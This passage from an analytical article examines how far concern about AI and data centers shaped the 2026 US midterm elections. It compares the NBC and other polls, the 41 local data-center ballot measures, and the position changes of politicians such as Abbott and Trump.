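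Other groups did try to make AI an issue. Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran advertisements about the AI positions of both Republicans and Democrats in Arizona, Montana, North Carolina and California. It also backed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who called AI the most important issue and linked it to jobs and affordability. He wanted a new federal agency for AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' record on AI in four states.

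### What the exit poll measured

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called it a "major" factor. The widely quoted 56% is the sum of these two figures.

Press reports describe that issue differently. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, call it data centers, while the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* calls it "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. Only "AI and data centers" clearly covers fear of AI itself, and even that phrase combines it with anger about power bills, so the 56% does not measure concern about AI safety.

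Similar results from several outlets also add less evidence than they seem to, because the outlets can be reporting the same survey. The polling firm SSRS interviewed about 80,000 registered voters between 19 October and 3 November for AP, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox News and others, according to IBTimes UK's *About Four in 10 Republican Voters Say Congress Isn't Doing Enough*.

AI looked far less important in other polls because voters had to compare it with other issues. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, collected several of these polls.

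| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered to a voter's choice | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The single most important issue in the vote for Congress | Less than 1% chose AI and data centers |
| Gallup | The importance of 11 issues | AI and data centers came tenth, ahead of climate change |

These results are compatible because a voter could call a data center near her home a major factor while caring more about prices, corruption and health care. She would count toward the 56% but not the 1%. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports that more than half of voters called government corruption crucial, and nearly as many said the same of the cost of living. Both shares are at least twice NBC's 23% for AI and data centers.

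Polls before the vote showed the same pattern. An AP-NORC poll found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI among voters' concerns, while another poll found that 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their community, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). A Marquette poll in Wisconsin also found strong opposition to data centers but greater concern about living costs, immigration and the economy.

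### The local votes

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and supporters of restrictions won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centers.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, as the Cato Institute emphasizes, so the total reflects Ohio more than the whole country. Some measures banned data centers or paused construction, while others limited energy use, required voters' approval for new projects or merely advised officials to act. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) includes a Kansas measure against a type of battery storage and a 180-day pause in Maine. Trackers' totals also differed. Late on election night, one listed 33 restrictions as passed or leading and about a dozen as still uncounted, which makes roughly 45 measures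 instead of 41.

A town is more likely to vote on data centers if someone there is already fighting one, so the places that hold such votes are not a random sample. But exit polls covering a much wider area also found opposition. In NBC's poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their community, and CBS News found majorities against one in the cities, suburbs and rural areas of each state it examined.

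Campaigners interpreted the results in line with their own causes. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers symbolize both energy prices and people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Lori Lodes of Climate Power thought the issue had "defined affordability". Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

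The reasons people give support Lodes better than Steinhauser. When The Conversation's survey asked 1,000 adults in August to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. But opinions of AI and of data centers are connected. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centers, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. A general dislike of AI may make people more likely to notice a data center's noise and water use.

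### Did the issue move votes?

Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but this is not enough to support CBS News' conclusion that their opposition benefited the party. Democrats won about 54% of the House vote, judging by the breakdowns in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). Because three quarters of voters opposed data centers, we would expect most of those opponents to have voted Democratic even if the issue had changed nobody's mind.

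The Conversation's survey is stronger evidence. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Some of that gap is explained by party, since 76% of Democrats opposed data centers, compared with 52% of Republicans. But opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

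Even so, the survey asked about data centers and voting plans at the same time, so views on data centers could have shaped voting plans, or the reverse. Trump had loudly supported data centers, and a voter who had turned against him over prices might have turned against them too. The researchers write only that the industry's unpopularity "may have contributed" to the Republican losses. Interviewing the same people in spring and autumn would be a better test, because it would show whether those who came to oppose data centers later changed their vote.

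Most Republican voters opposed local data centers, but only 6% of Republicans voted for a Democrat, up from 5% in 2024, according to The National Memo. Republicans made up a third of the voters, so that increase would add about 0.7 points to the Democrats' national lead, which was about 10 points. Even if AI caused the entire increase, it would explain very little of that lead.

This calculation leaves out two groups. Among people who had voted in 2024, more Republicans than Democrats stayed home, and data centers may have discouraged some of those Republicans. Some former Republicans may also have told pollsters they were independents, a group that favored Democrats by 56% to 39%. Prices and Trump himself are likelier explanations than data centers for most of these lost votes. About two thirds of voters thought his policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voters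 backed Democrats. In its main account of the exit polls, CBS News (2026) also blamed economic issues for the Republican defeat.

The economic and data center explanations overlap, however, because a voter may blame a data center for her electricity bill. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Husted by 50% to 45% after a campaign in which Husted's vote for data center tax breaks became a major issue. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had warned that data centers were an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck". That warning is better evidence than a campaigner's claim after the fact, because party strategists have no reason to invent a weakness in their own candidate. The issue may have mattered in some close races without deciding the national result.

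### Politicians before and after the vote

Several Republicans changed position on data centers before the election. Governor Greg Abbott had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", then announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centers. Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, also changed position and lost his Senate race to James Talarico. The reversals show that these politicians feared the issue, but they came too late or seemed too insincere to prevent the losses.

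Republicans now have a president who wants more data centers and voters who mostly don't want one nearby. Before the election, Trump said Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without data centers. Many Republican candidates still distanced themselves from unrestricted construction.

Democrats agree more about opposing Trump than about what to do instead. Edwards-Levy (2026), in *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, describes their voters as split over which issues matter most. On AI, Senator Bernie Sanders cited the local results as a reason for a national ban on data centers, and Matt Little, a House candidate in Minnesota, also supported a ban. Scott Wiener, a House candidate in California, was better known for a bill to make AI companies more transparent. These policies address different problems, and a Democrat who wants construction jobs could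 support transparency rules but not a data center ban.

Trump kept his position on data centers after the vote. Within days he threatened to penalize American companies that build them overseas, which would leave those companies to deal with the towns that had just voted against data centers. He announced the "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi 17 days after the election. If this was a response to the voters, it addressed a part of the issue that few of them had named and would not lower their electricity bills.
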